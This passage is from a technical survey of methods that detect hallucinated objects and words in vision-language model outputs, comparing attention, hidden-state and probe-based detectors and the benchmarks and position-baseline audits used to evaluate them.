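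Neither method can detect an error that the model makes every time. If all ten answers mention a dog, the score is zero whether or not the image contains one. Both methods also need several extra answers for each question, which uses up much of the compute saved by not running a judge model.

### Attention to the image and to earlier words

A model that writes "dog" because it has processed a dog in the image should give the relevant patches more attention than a model that is guessing from context. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, turned this idea into the Summed Visual Attention Ratio (SVAR). Let A(l, h, t, i) be the attention weight from token t to item i in layer l and attention head h, and let H be the number of heads. Then:

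SVAR(t) = (1/H) · Σ_l Σ_h Σ_i A(l, h, t, i), for layers 5 to 18 and all image patches i

A low SVAR suggests a hallucination. Jiang and colleagues chose which layers to use by studying LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers. Attention to the image was consistently high from layer 5 to layer 26. When they decoded the hidden states of image patches into words, the words had little to do with the image up to layer 18 but matched it from layer 19 on. They concluded that layers 5 to 18 pass visual information to the object token and layers 19 to 26 interpret it. In layers 5 to 18, attention to the image was noticeably lower for hallucinated objects than for real ones.

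On 2,000 COCO photographs with 4,397 real and 1,842 hallucinated object mentions, SVAR had an AUROC of 0.74 and an average precision of 0.88. Jiang and colleagues counted the real objects as positives, so guessing would have given an average precision of 0.70. Several later papers do the same, so their AUPRC values aren't comparable with values from papers that count hallucinated objects as positives.

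Jiang and colleagues also increased the model's attention to the image in layers 5 to 18 while it was writing. The share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 53.0% to 25.0%. The same change in layers 19 to 26 had no benefit, which suggests that weak attention in the earlier layers helps cause the error. However, part of the improvement probably comes from naming fewer objects. When Song, Luo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy*, recall fell from 78.1% to 69.2%.

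The Prelim Attention Score (PAS) adds up attention to the caption's earlier words instead of the image:

PAS(t) = (1/H) · Σ_h Σ_j A(0, h, t, j), for the first layer (numbered 0) and all earlier caption tokens j

A high PAS suggests that the model is inferring the object from its own text. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues first tested this more directly by measuring how much the image changes the prediction. They kept the caption written so far, replaced the photograph with a series of others that together show every object category, and averaged the object's logit across them. If the original photograph raised the logit only slightly above this average, the object was more likely to be hallucinated. On LLaVA-1.5-7B and COCO, this comparison had an AUROC of 0.766, while PAS reached 0.842 without the dozens of extra passes needed for the replacement images. Across three VLMs and two datasets, PAS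 averaged 0.850 and SVAR 0.803, although SVAR did better on MiniGPT-4.

PAS detects hallucinations well in this test, but it is less clear why. A token's attention weights always add up to 1, so more attention to the caption leaves less for the image, the prompt and the marker at the start of the text. In LLaVA's first layer, attention to the caption had an AUROC of 0.842 and attention to the image 0.841. Attention to the start marker, which contains no information about the photograph or the caption, had an AUROC of 0.831. PAS also adds up attention over more words later in a caption, so it may partly measure a word's position, a problem that audits in 2026 examined.

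### How attention spreads and shifts

The total amount of attention doesn't show where in the image it goes. Song and colleagues measure whether it is concentrated on one kind of thing. A separate segmentation model divides the photograph into regions such as "chair" and "floor". The method then calculates the share p(c) of the visual attention that goes to each of the C classes of region:

SAE = −(1 / log C) · Σ_c p(c) · log p(c)

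Segmentation-based attention entropy (SAE) is 0 when all the attention goes to one class and 1 when it is spread evenly across classes. Grouping the patches by class matters because a large dog, or three dogs, would spread attention over many patches without any confusion about what they show. The final reliability score is M · (1 − SAE), where M is the total attention to the image, averaged over heads and the middle layers. The score is high only if the model gives the image a lot of attention and concentrates it on a few classes.

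On 1,000 COCO photographs, the score had an AUROC of 0.766 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with 0.749 for Jiang and colleagues' measure. For the 13B version, the figures were 0.757 and 0.747. These gains are small, given that the method needs an additional model.

Wen and colleagues follow attention from layer to layer in a method called CADMP. Let aₗ(i) be the share of visual attention that patch i gets in layer l. The drift between neighbouring layers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

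Kₗ = Σ_i aₗ(i) · log [aₗ(i) / aₗ₋₁(i)]

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, hallucinated objects had larger drifts on average, especially between layers 8 and 16. Drift alone can't show whether the word depends on what is in the image, so CADMP adds a test:

1. Find the largest drift and take the attention map of the layer just before it.
2. Cover the 30% of the image with the most attention in grey.
3. Run the model again with the same caption so far, and measure how much the probability of the object word falls.

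Covering a real dog in the image should make the word "dog" less probable, unless the word came from the language prior, in which case its probability should stay the same. A small neural network trained on labelled mentions combines the drifts with the probabilities before and after covering. On COCO captions, its AUROC was 0.874 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 0.826 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.871 for InternVL-2.5-4B.

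A weakness of the covering step is that a model may still report an object hidden by a patch, as the POPEv2 results suggest, so the probability of a real object may not fall much either.

### Decoding image patches into words

A third approach looks for the object in the hidden states of the image patches. The model's output layer normally receives only the decoder's final hidden state, but the logit lens applies it to any other hidden state. For a patch that shows part of a chair, the result may give "chair" a high probability.

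Internal Confidence, from *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations* (2024), is the highest probability that the logit lens gives to an object o in any patch i and any layer l:

IC(o) = max over l and i of softmax(W · hₗ,ᵢ)ₒ

W is the matrix of the output layer, and hₗ,ᵢ is the hidden state of the patch. Patches with a high value for an object tended to show that object, so the method can also indicate where it is.

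In most VLMs the image comes before the text, and each hidden state depends only on what precedes it. The caption therefore can't affect Internal Confidence, but an error by the vision encoder can raise it. The score is also sensitive to single outliers because it is a maximum over all patches and layers. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 576 patches and 32 layers, so one high value among 18,432 is enough to make an absent object look real.

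Contextual Lens compares the patches with the hidden state of the word in its sentence, hₗ,ₒ, instead of its entry in the vocabulary:

CL(o) = max over l and i of cos(hₗ,ᵢ, hₗ,ₒ)

That hidden state reflects the surrounding text, so it could in principle represent a red apron differently from a blue one. But the text can also make it misleading. When Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tested the method on COCO captions, its AUROC ranged from 0.59 for LLaVA-NeXT to 0.83 for MiniGPT-4.

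GLSim combines two similarities. The global one compares the object word with the last token of the prompt, whose hidden state combines information from the whole image and the request. The local one compares the word with the k patches where the logit lens gives the object the highest probability:

GLSim(o) = w · cos(h_prompt, hₒ) + (1 − w) · (1/k) · Σ_i cos(hᵢ, hₒ)

The weight w sets the balance between global and local similarity. A dog may fit a domestic scene and so get a high global similarity, but its local similarity should be low if no patch resembles a dog.

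### Probes trained on labelled mentions

The formulas above combine the signals in a fixed way. A probe learns how to combine them from labelled examples, which can make detection much more accurate. SVAR adds up 448 attention values, one for each of 32 heads in 14 layers. Jiang and colleagues gave the same values to a small neural network as separate inputs, and it reached an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.74 for the sum. A network that used only layers 0 to 4 also reached 0.90. The middle layers are useful for a simple formula, but a trained probe can find about as much information in other layers.

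MetaToken, by Fieback, Spiegelberg and Gottschalk (2024), in *MetaToken*, uses 42 inputs for VLMs with 32 attention heads. They include:

- the relative position of the object in the caption and how often the caption names it
- the average attention to the image in each head
- the log probability of the object, alone and added up over the caption so far
- the entropy and several other measures of how spread out the probabilities are.

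The classifier is either logistic regression or gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. Fieback and colleagues trained it on captions that four VLMs wrote for COCO photographs and street scenes, with labels from CHAIR. The best AUROC was 0.92 and the best AUPRC was 0.84, with hallucinated objects counted as positives.

MetaToken's scores can also be used as probabilities. Their expected calibration error, the average gap between the predicted and actual hallucination rates, was between 0.8% and 2.0%, so roughly 30% of objects with a score of about 30% should be hallucinated. SVAR and GLSim only rank the objects, so the hallucination rate at a given score has to be measured separately.

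DHCP (2025) trains a classifier on the pattern of attention from the generated text to the image across the model's layers. In Wen and colleagues' comparison, its AUROC on LLaVA-1.5-7B was 0.818 for COCO captions and 0.922 for Pascal VOC, a dataset with 20 object categories. On POPE, its AUROC was only 0.607, compared with 0.811 for entropy.

### Predicting an error before the first word

*HALP* applies probes before the VLM has written anything. The model processes the image and the question once, and three separate probes each read one kind of representation:

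- **Visual features**: the average output of the vision encoder, before the language model processes it.
- **Vision token**: the decoder's hidden state at the last image position.
- **Query token**: the hidden state at the last position of the question, which can draw on both the image and the question.

The data are 10,000 questions from six benchmarks. A judge model labelled each VLM answer as hallucinated or not by comparing it with the reference answer. With hidden states from the last layer, the average AUROC over eight VLMs was 0.69 for the visual features, 0.69 for the vision token and 0.87 for the query token. The query token had the highest AUROC on seven models, including 0.93 on Gemma-3-12B. On FastVLM-7B, the vision token was best with 0.70, and the query token reached 0.61.

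An early warning lets a system decline a question or pass it to a stronger model before generating a bad answer. But the score covers the whole answer, so it can't identify which object in a caption is hallucinated. Some of the AUROC may come from recognizing difficult kinds of question, since the six benchmarks range from simple object questions to mathematics and visual illusions. A probe that has learned which kinds usually go wrong could score well without any information about the particular image.

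### The dog in four methods

The caption of the woman and the tray shows how the approaches can disagree. The table uses invented numbers to compare the hallucinated dog with the real knife.

| Method | Dog | Knife | More suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 1.90 | 2.12 | Knife |
| PAS | 0.25 | 0.12 | Dog |
| Internal Confidence | 0.04 | 0.61 | Dog |
| Trained probe | 64% | 11% | Dog |

The model gave "dog" a probability of only 15% and "knife" only 12%, because many other words could have followed "Two bowls and a". NLL is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so it is higher for "knife" and ranks the real knife as the more likely hallucination.

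Suppose that 30% of the attention from "dog" goes to the image, 25% to earlier words of the caption, and the rest to the prompt and the start marker. For "knife", 50% goes to the image and 12% to earlier words. "Dog" has the higher PAS, so it is treated as more likely to be hallucinated.

Internal Confidence uses the logit lens to decode every patch in every layer. The highest probability for "dog" is 4%, at a patch in the shadow under the chair. A patch on the tray gives "knife" a probability of 61%.

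The probe is a logistic regression in the style of MetaToken, with three inputs instead of 42. It calculates z = 0.5 · NLL + 4 · position − 10 · image attention and converts z into a probability of hallucination, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). "Dog" is word 21 of 32, so its position is 0.66 and z is 0.95 + 2.64 − 3.00 = 0.59, which gives 64%. For the knife, at position 0.47, z is 1.06 + 1.88 − 5.00 = −2.06, which gives 11%. The NLL is misleading here because it is slightly higher for the knife, but the other two inputs outweigh it. Position adds a lot to the dog's score, although it provides no evidence about the photograph.

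### Separating image evidence from textual expectation

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues argue that most earlier signals measure how strongly a model supports a word without showing where the support comes from. Their detector, VisER, gives each mention two scores.

Visual Evidence (VE) starts with the global similarity used in GLSim and reduces it when the patches contain little evidence of the object:

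VE(o) = cos(h_prompt, hₒ) · σ(m(o) / τ)

Here m(o) is the sum of the logit-lens probabilities of the object over all patches, and τ is the typical size of this sum on a set of unlabelled images. The function σ turns the ratio into a number between 0.5 and 1, so a complete lack of evidence halves the score.

Visual Reliance (VR) compares support from the image with support from the caption:

VR(o) = S_img / (S_img + S_text)

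S_img is the similarity between the object word and the patches, with more weight on patches where the logit lens finds the object. S_text is the average similarity between the object word and the most similar earlier words in the caption. The final score is a weighted average of VE and VR, and a low value suggests a hallucination.

Two examples from the paper show why both VR and VE are useful. In the first, a caption of a bathroom mentions toothbrushes that aren't there. Toothbrushes fit the scene, but VR is low because the text supports them more than the image does. In the second, poles and body movement in a skateboarding picture lead a model to mention a ski. VR is high because the misleading cues come from the image, but VE is low because no patch looks like a ski.

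On 500 COCO photographs, VisER averaged an AUROC of 0.849 across four VLMs, and GLSim, the next best method, averaged 0.813. On four other VLMs, including Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, VisER averaged 0.817 and PAS averaged 0.774. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, VE alone reached 0.839, VR alone reached 0.782, and the two combined reached 0.862.

The evidence that VisER separates the two sources is weaker. When Hasanebrahimi and colleagues replaced the photographs with a blank image but kept the captions, the AUROC fell from 0.862 to 0.714 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 0.838 to 0.619 for the 13B version. VisER therefore uses the image, but the 7B model's 0.714 with a blank image means that part of its success comes from something else. In another test, removing the earlier words left VR no better than guessing. This follows from the formula, because without earlier words S_text is zero and VR is almost exactly 1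 for every object.

S_text is also a rough measure of expectation, because it detects earlier words with a similar meaning but not whether the model used them. In the example caption, the real knife comes soon after the related word "bowls", while nothing before "dog" resembles it. VR could therefore count against the knife and in favour of the dog.

VisER did better than asking the model directly. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B a POPE question about each object in its own captions. On equal numbers of real and hallucinated objects, the model's answers were right 67.8% of the time, while VisER was right 78.7% of the time. The model confirmed many of its own hallucinations, so the F1 for hallucinated objects was only 54.8 with the questions, compared with 79.4 with VisER. Checking took 3.19 seconds with the questions and 2.36 seconds with VisER.

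### The same detector in different papers

Three of the papers tested overlapping sets of detectors on LLaVA-1.5-7B, with captions of COCO photographs. The table gives the AUROCs from each paper.

| Detector | Hoang-Xuan and colleagues | Wen and colleagues | Hasanebrahimi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 0.565 | 0.715 | 0.703 |
| Entropy | 0.717 | 0.726 | 0.714 |
| Internal Confidence | 0.751 | 0.765 | 0.739 |
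| GLSim | 0.641 | 0.529 | 0.841 |
| SVAR | 0.815 | 0.809 | 0.744 |
| PAS | 0.842 | – | 0.825 |
| DHCP | – | 0.818 | – |
| CADMP | – | 0.874 | – |
| VisER | – | – | 0.862 |

GLSim is barely better than guessing in one paper and the best of the older methods in another. It has four settings (two layers, the number of patches and the weight w), and a poor choice could explain some of the difference. The papers also used different samples of photographs, and at least two of them used different prompts. Entropy and Internal Confidence have no layers or weights to choose and vary much less between papers, but NLL has none either and still varies by 0.15.

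In each column, the paper's own method ranks first. Researchers usually know best how to set up their own method, so a lead of two or three points is weak evidence that the new method is better. The independent comparison by Chen, Yang and colleagues is more useful for ranking the methods.

### Cost, access and labels

| Methods | Extra work | Signals used | Trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL, entropy | Almost none | Token probabilities | No |
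| Semantic entropy, VL-Uncertainty | Several more answers | Text of the answers | No |
| SVAR, PAS | Adding up weights | Attention | No |
| SAE | A segmentation model | Attention | No |
| Internal Confidence, Contextual Lens, GLSim, VisER | Comparing or decoding hidden states | Hidden states | No |
| CADMP | Another pass per object | Attention, probabilities | Yes |
| MetaToken | A small classifier | Attention, probabilities | Yes |
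| DHCP | A small classifier | Attention | Yes |
| HALP | A small classifier | Hidden states | Yes |

Most of these methods take little compute compared with a judge model, but they differ in how much memory they need. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, Hoang-Xuan and colleagues measured 16 GB of GPU memory for entropy, 18 GB for SVAR and PAS, 19 GB for GLSim and 30 GB for Internal Confidence, which decodes every patch in every layer. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues needed 15.8 GB for Internal Confidence and 13.3 GB each for entropy and VisER, so memory use depends as much on the implementation as on the method. When Song and colleagues ran the segmentation model during captioning, in a version that also adjusts the attention, speed fell from 17.3 to 14.4 tokens per second.

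Limited access to a model's internals restricts the choice of method more than cost does. Companies that offer a VLM only as an online service generally don't provide its attention weights or hidden states. Users of such a model can compare repeated answers, use token probabilities if the service returns them, or have a judge check the output. The other methods require a model with downloadable weights.

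Methods that need no training still need some labelled examples in practice, to choose a threshold and often the layers as well. For VLMs that the original papers hadn't covered, Chen, Yang and colleagues chose the settings of SVAR, PAS, Contextual Lens and GLSim on 500 labelled photographs per model. Probes need more labelled examples. Fieback and colleagues trained MetaToken on captions of 4,000 photographs, and a probe for one VLM may not work on another. CHAIR can label captions without further annotation wherever COCO's annotations exist, but a probe trained on those labels also learns CHAIR's mistakes, such as flagging the cake in the example caption.

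## Marking the exact words that are wrong, from 2025

A flagged sentence doesn't tell an editor which word to change, and an object list like CHAIR's can't catch the red apron. Word-level labels cover every kind of error and show where it is:

> A woman in a **red** apron stands by the window. **Two** bowls and a knife lie on the tray. A **dog** sits under a chair. The tray has room for a cake.

Relation errors can be marked too. If the caption put the knife under the tray, the wrong word would be "under". But the marks don't always show how much text has to change. Changing "red" to "blue" corrects the first sentence, while the whole sentence about the dog has to be deleted.

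M-HalDetect and HalDec-Bench already marked false segments, but these can include correct words. The newer datasets label single words or tokens, and they differ mainly in where the errors come from. Some researchers insert errors into correct text, and others collect errors that models make.

### HalLoc: errors inserted into correct text

*HalLoc* has 155,953 samples. Labelling that many by hand would be very expensive, so its pipeline starts from correct text and adds errors at known positions:

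1. **Choose a question.** The questions come from GQA, a dataset whose images have detailed labels for objects, attributes and relations.
2. **Choose a plausible wrong answer.** GPT-4 may borrow a property from something else in the image, so that a shelf becomes a glass shelf because there is a glass window. It may also pick something that often accompanies the object. Other wrong answers come from GQA itself, or from two VLMs whose answers three further VLMs all rejected.
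3. **Insert it.** GPT-4 finds a suitable place in a correct text about the same image and writes the wrong answer there.
4. **Check the result.** GPT-4 verifies the new text, with up to three attempts.

Even GPT-4 had difficulty inserting errors. In captions, it succeeded for 57% of object errors, 33% of attribute errors, 30% of relation errors and 61% of scene errors. Human checkers then examined 100 samples from each part of the dataset and found that 91% of the labeled errors were real errors, so some of the labels are wrong.

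| Part | Samples | Average length in words | Hallucinated words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions | 55,854 | 1.05 | 91% |
| Instruction following | 60,862 | 7.21 | 28% |
| Captions | 39,237 | 57.53 | 5% |

The detector trained on this data, HalLocalizer, is small enough to run while a VLM generates text. It gives each token four probabilities, one for each type of error. Both versions of the detector process the image with their own vision encoder. One also takes the VLM's hidden states as input, and the other takes the text instead. The table shows F1 for the text version and for the version that takes hidden states from the VLM InternVL.

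| Error type | Answers (hidden states / text) | Instructions (hidden states / text) | Captions (hidden states / text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 0.71 / 0.69 | 0.79 / 0.82 | 0.58 / 0.68 |
| Attribute | 0.94 / 0.77 | 0.95 / 0.97 | 0.37 / 0.64 |
| Relation | 0.71 / 0.60 | 0.84 / 0.83 | 0.46 / 0.71 |
| Scene | 0.93 / 0.81 | 0.94 / 0.94 | 0.25 / 0.76 |

The scores on captions are the most informative, because errors are rare in captions and flagging every word would give an F1 of 0.02 or less. CHAIR had an F1 of 0.04 on object errors in captions. For all error types together, token probability had an F1 of 0.17, compared with 0.71 for HalLocalizer. On the one-word answers, token probability and HalLocalizer both had an overall F1 of 0.95, but flagging every word would give the same score, since 91% of the words are wrong.

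Surprisingly, hidden states made detection worse in captions. *HalLoc* suggests that they convey uncertainty less reliably in longer text, but leaves the question open. Another possible reason is that InternVL processed these captions but didn't write them, so its hidden states may lack the signals that accompany its own mistakes.

One test raises doubts about how much HalLocalizer depends on the image. Adding noise to the parts of the image that show correctly described objects should make those objects harder to confirm, but the average hallucination probability rose only from 19.7% to 20.8% at the strongest noise setting. The noise may have been too weak to matter, or HalLocalizer may rely mostly on the text.

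### HalluWord: errors that models make themselves

*HalluWord*, from November 2026, contains 91,869 answers that six VLMs gave to questions about images. Shi and colleagues left the answers unmodified. The test set has 9,000 of the answers, half of them about AI-generated images. All six models answered the same questions, so differences between the models don't come from the images or the prompts.

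Two AI models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude 5.0 Opus, independently marked the words that were wrong in each answer, with access to the correct answer. Their marks were identical for 83.3% of the answers. Where the marks partly overlapped (8.2%), Shi and colleagues kept the words both models had marked and had people review the others. People also reviewed the remaining 8.4% of answers. This takes much less human work than marking every answer by hand, but an error that both models make enters the labels without human review.

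The table compares detectors by word-level F1, in percent. Shi and colleagues trained their detectors without any hallucination labels for answers by Qwen3.5-4B. Flagging every word would give an F1 of about 16 over the whole test set.

| Detector | Average for five VLMs | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| NLL | 25.8 | 22.8 |
| Best probes, trained separately for each VLM | 57.8 | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B, prompted | 57.6 | 52.4 |
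| Gemini 3.8 Flash, prompted | 69.4 | 63.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, prompted | 70.5 | 65.8 |
| OmniDetect | 70.1 | 64.5 |

GPT-6.1 Sol has an advantage because it helped make the labels, and OmniDetect was trained on labels made in the same way. Gemini 3.8 Flash was not used for the labelling and scored only about a point lower than either of them, so the advantage is probably small.

OmniDetect did best on questions about text in the image (80.7) and counts (80.3), and worst on size (59.0) and shape (60.3). But in HalDec-Bench, wrong numbers were among the hardest errors to detect. This may be because a question like "How many cars are in the image?" makes it obvious which word to check, while a number in the middle of a caption is easy to miss.

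### Why a probe does not carry over to another model

A probe trained on LLaVA can't be applied directly to Qwen. Their hidden states may have different lengths, and even when the lengths match, the same position can represent different things. The models also split words into different tokens and make different kinds of mistakes. Training a new probe for each VLM avoids these problems but requires new labels each time. Shi and colleagues propose two ways to reuse a detector.

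**OmniProbe** translates one model's hidden states into another's:

1. Train a probe on LLaVA's hidden states and labelled words, then freeze it.
2. Run LLaVA on answers that the other VLM wrote. Both models now have a hidden state for every word of the same text.
3. Fit a linear map from the other model's hidden states to LLaVA's.
4. To check a new answer, pass the other model's hidden states through the map and into the frozen probe.

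The third step finds the matrix W that minimizes:

Σ_w ‖W(u_w − μ_u) − (z_w − μ_z)‖² + λ‖W‖²

Here u_w is the other model's hidden state for word w, z_w is LLaVA's (compressed to 256 numbers), and μ_u and μ_z are their averages. The last term keeps the entries of W small. This requires no hallucination labels for the new model.

The map preserves much of the probe's accuracy. On four VLMs, OmniProbe's F1 averages 49.5, compared with 55.1 for similar probes trained on each model's own labels. The loss is about two points for Qwen2.5-VL-3B but twelve for GLM-4.6V-Flash. On Qwen3.5-4B, OmniProbe reached an F1 of 47.8. Shi and colleagues also took the probe from each of the six models in turn. The average F1 on the other five was between 49 and 54, so the method doesn't depend on starting from LLaVA.

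**OmniDetect** avoids the problem by not using the internals of the model that wrote the answer. It is a separate VLM, Qwen3.8-27B, that receives the image, the question and the answer and gives each word a probability of being hallucinated. The detector first trains on the labelled words. It then learns to match the probabilities of a teacher, a frozen copy that, unlike the detector, also sees the correct answer.

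Most of the improvement came from training on the labels. F1 was 57.6 with prompting alone, 68.1 after training on labels only, and 70.1 with both stages. Giving the finished detector the correct answer raised F1 only to 74.2, which means many of the remaining errors don't come from failing to answer the question.

OmniDetect scored 5.6 points lower on Qwen3.5-4B than on the five VLMs it was trained on. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had no such training, also scored 4.7 and 5.5 points lower. Qwen3.5-4B's errors thus seem harder for any detector to find, and OmniDetect performs nearly as well on a new VLM once that difficulty is taken into account. However, it requires running a 27-billion-parameter model to check answers from much smaller ones. OmniProbe needs far less compute but scores about 17 points lower on the same answers.

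### Inserted errors are easier to find

Shi and colleagues also tested OmniProbe on the instruction part of *HalLoc*, with the same six VLMs. The average F1 after transfer was 84.9, compared with about 50 on *HalluWord*. Part of this gap comes from *HalLoc*'s higher hallucination rate, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. Flagging every word would give an F1 of about 44 on the *HalLoc* sentences and 16 on *HalluWord*.

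*DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison because it tests the same detectors on natural and inserted errors in captions of the same 1,000 images. The images include photographs, charts, posters, film frames and screenshots. Gemini 3 Pro wrote captions averaging about 200 words, and annotators marked the natural errors by correcting them. Another model then inserted new errors into the corrected captions. The table shows F1 for marking the exact tokens that are wrong.

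| Detector | Natural errors | Inserted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Gemini 3 Pro was checking its own captions in the first column, but most of the other detectors show a similar gap, so shared blind spots can't be the whole explanation. The mix of errors also differs. For instance, errors about the scene or camera were rare among the natural errors but common among the inserted ones.

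Inserted errors can be obvious from the text alone, so Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 look for them without the image and discarded those it found. Two rounds of this lowered GPT-5.2's F1 with the image from 0.63 to 0.43, and a smaller Qwen model's from 0.57 to 0.39. Many of the original errors could therefore be detected as odd statements without the image.

The detectors ranked similarly on both kinds of error, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86 for F1. Inserted errors are therefore useful for ranking detectors, but scores on them greatly overstate how well the detectors will work on real captions.

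Natural errors also vary in difficulty. Prompted models reached an F1 of about 70% on *HalluWord* but no more than 13% on these long captions. The detectors in *HalluWord* are newer, its answers are much shorter, and each question indicates what to check. Gemini 3 Pro's captions contain dozens of details, and its mistakes are subtler than those of a small VLM.

Training on inserted errors gives a detector many examples of each error type, including rare ones, with exact positions. The detector can learn to recognize mismatches between words and images, but it can also learn to recognize GPT-4's edits. Natural errors are mistakes that VLMs actually make, in their original contexts, and they let a probe learn from the hidden states that accompany a real mistake. However, common errors dominate this data, and a detector may learn error patterns specific to a few models that will soon be out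 of date.

*Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) combines 18,400 outputs from five VLMs with 1,600 answers containing deliberate human-written mistakes, in four languages. Only 400 of the 1,600 are original, and the rest are corrected machine translations. Annotators agreed most on the human-written answers and least on randomly chosen model outputs. The human-written answers are therefore a cleaner test, and they don't depend on any particular VLM, but clear-cut mistakes may also be easier to detect.

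### Where an error begins and ends

Even when annotators agree that an answer is wrong, they may mark different words. In an example from Mickus and colleagues, three annotators marked an answer describing a black sheep grazing with its head down in the grass. One marked the whole answer, another marked two long passages, and the third marked four shorter ones.

The SHROOM-Visions competition used this dataset and scored detectors by intersection over union (IoU), the number of characters marked by both the detector and the annotators divided by the number marked by either. If the annotators mark "red" and the detector marks "red apron", the IoU is 3/9, or 0.33, even though the detector found the error. The best systems averaged 0.51 across the four languages, according to Vázquez and colleagues. Some of the gap between that average and a perfect score of 1 therefore comes from disagreement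 about boundaries rather than missed errors.

Small differences in marking conventions also affect scores. *Sckwoky at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), which describes one of the competing systems, gives "a banana" as the text to mark for an invented banana, whereas *HalluWord* would mark only "banana". A detector trained under one rule loses points under the other even if it makes no mistake about the image.

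### The cost of labels

Marking words by hand is slow. Wang and colleagues paid an annotation company 12 yuan for each correct caption and 17 yuan for each caption with errors, because finding the errors takes careful comparison with the image. *ZINA* (2026) used 211 annotators to mark 6,900 outputs from twelve VLMs and added 20,000 synthetic samples.

Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, labeled training captions without marking them by hand. They had LLaVA-1.5 describe 2,000 images, used a language model to extract the objects mentioned, and checked for those objects in the images with three object detectors. If an object seemed to be absent, they marked its whole sentence as inaccurate, except for phrases containing an object that was present. These labels are crude because they depend only on whether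 objects are present, so they miss errors such as calling an apron red when it is another color.

Sun and colleagues then trained a classifier on the difference between LLaVA's hidden states with and without the image. Its F1 for inaccurate tokens was 0.72, compared with 0.66 for a classifier that used only the hidden states with the image. A classifier that used only the hidden states without the image still reached 0.64, probably because it had learned that errors tend to come late in a caption. They expect the classifier to need retraining for other VLMs.

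### Aerial photographs and correction

Detectors trained on everyday photographs may fail on other kinds of image, such as drone pictures, where objects are small and appear from unusual angles. Basak, De and Desarkar (2026), in *Fine-Grained Generative Hallucination Detection and Correction for Aerial Image Captioning*, trained detectors on 4,884 captions with hand-marked errors and tested them on 1,232 others. The detectors receive an image and its caption and write out the wrong words.

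| Detector | F1 |
|---|---|
| Always answers "no errors" | 43.0 |
| HalLocalizer, retrained on aerial captions | 51.7 |
| InternVL3-8B, trained to label each token | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning, prompted | 70.0 |
| InternVL3-8B, trained to write the wrong words | 79.3 |

About half the captions have no errors, and a detector gets full credit for marking none in them, which is why the first row is so high. These scores can't be compared with those on *HalluWord*. The table suggests that a few thousand labelled captions from the right domain are enough for a small model to beat a prompted commercial one. HalLocalizer's low score seems largely due to its older, smaller base model, since InternVL3-8B did much better at the same kind of labelling.

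Basak and colleagues then gave the flagged words to another VLM, Gemma 4, and asked it to correct the captions. The share of captions naming an absent object fell from 47.9% to 19.7%. Gemma did about equally well on this measure without seeing the image, because deleting a wrong word is enough to improve the score. But seeing the image made the corrections better. When one caption called an auto-rickshaw a car, models that saw the image changed "car" to "auto-rickshaw", while models that didn't see it only deleted the word.

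## What the detectors respond to: the audits of 2026

Hallucinated objects tend to come late in a caption, so a detector could do well in tests by giving higher scores to later words, whatever the image shows. Three research groups examined this possibility in 2026. One also tested how detectors handle objects that a caption mentions but doesn't describe as present in the image.

### Position as a detector

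Chen, Yang and colleagues ran seven training-free detectors on captions that six VLMs wrote for 5,000 COCO photographs. They added a baseline that ignores the image and the meaning of the caption. It scores each object by the position of its first token, so an object at token 50 counts as more suspicious than one at token 10. The table shows averages over the six VLMs and includes a repeat of the test on Objects365, another dataset of labelled photographs.

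| Detector | AUROC, COCO | AUPRC, COCO | AUROC, Objects365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.500 | 0.214 | 0.500 |
| NLL | 0.703 | 0.410 | 0.639 |
| Entropy | 0.719 | 0.422 | 0.644 |
| Contextual Lens | 0.732 | 0.434 | 0.618 |
| Internal Confidence | 0.762 | 0.481 | 0.669 |
| GLSim | 0.795 | 0.493 | 0.714 |
| **Position** | 0.797 | 0.455 | 0.660 |
| **Position divided by caption length** | 0.805 | 0.490 | 0.665 |
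| PAS | 0.812 | 0.487 | 0.686 |
| SVAR | 0.813 | 0.504 | 0.701 |

On COCO, position alone had a higher AUROC than five of the seven detectors and came within 0.016 of the best one. Dividing position by the caption's length helps a little, although a system can do this only once the caption is complete. On both LLaVA-1.5 models, this length-adjusted position beat every detector, with an AUROC of about 0.85. PAS reached 0.842 on LLaVA-1.5-7B in its original paper, roughly the same as counting tokens.

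The detectors have a clearer lead over position on newer models. The best one led by 4 points on InternVL2-8B, 5 on Qwen3-VL-8B and 8 on Gemma-4-E4B. Position is also a weaker signal on Objects365, where its AUROC was below 0.57 for Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4. Many detector papers rely heavily on LLaVA-1.5 and COCO, a combination on which position works especially well. Chen, Yang and colleagues recommend comparing every new detector with the position baseline.

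### Why hallucinations come late

One common explanation for why large vision-language models (LVLMs) hallucinate more in longer responses is that errors accumulate, since a longer text contains more false words for the model to build on. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues suggest instead that a model first describes what it recognizes, then keeps writing after it runs out of such things because a detailed description seems to need more.

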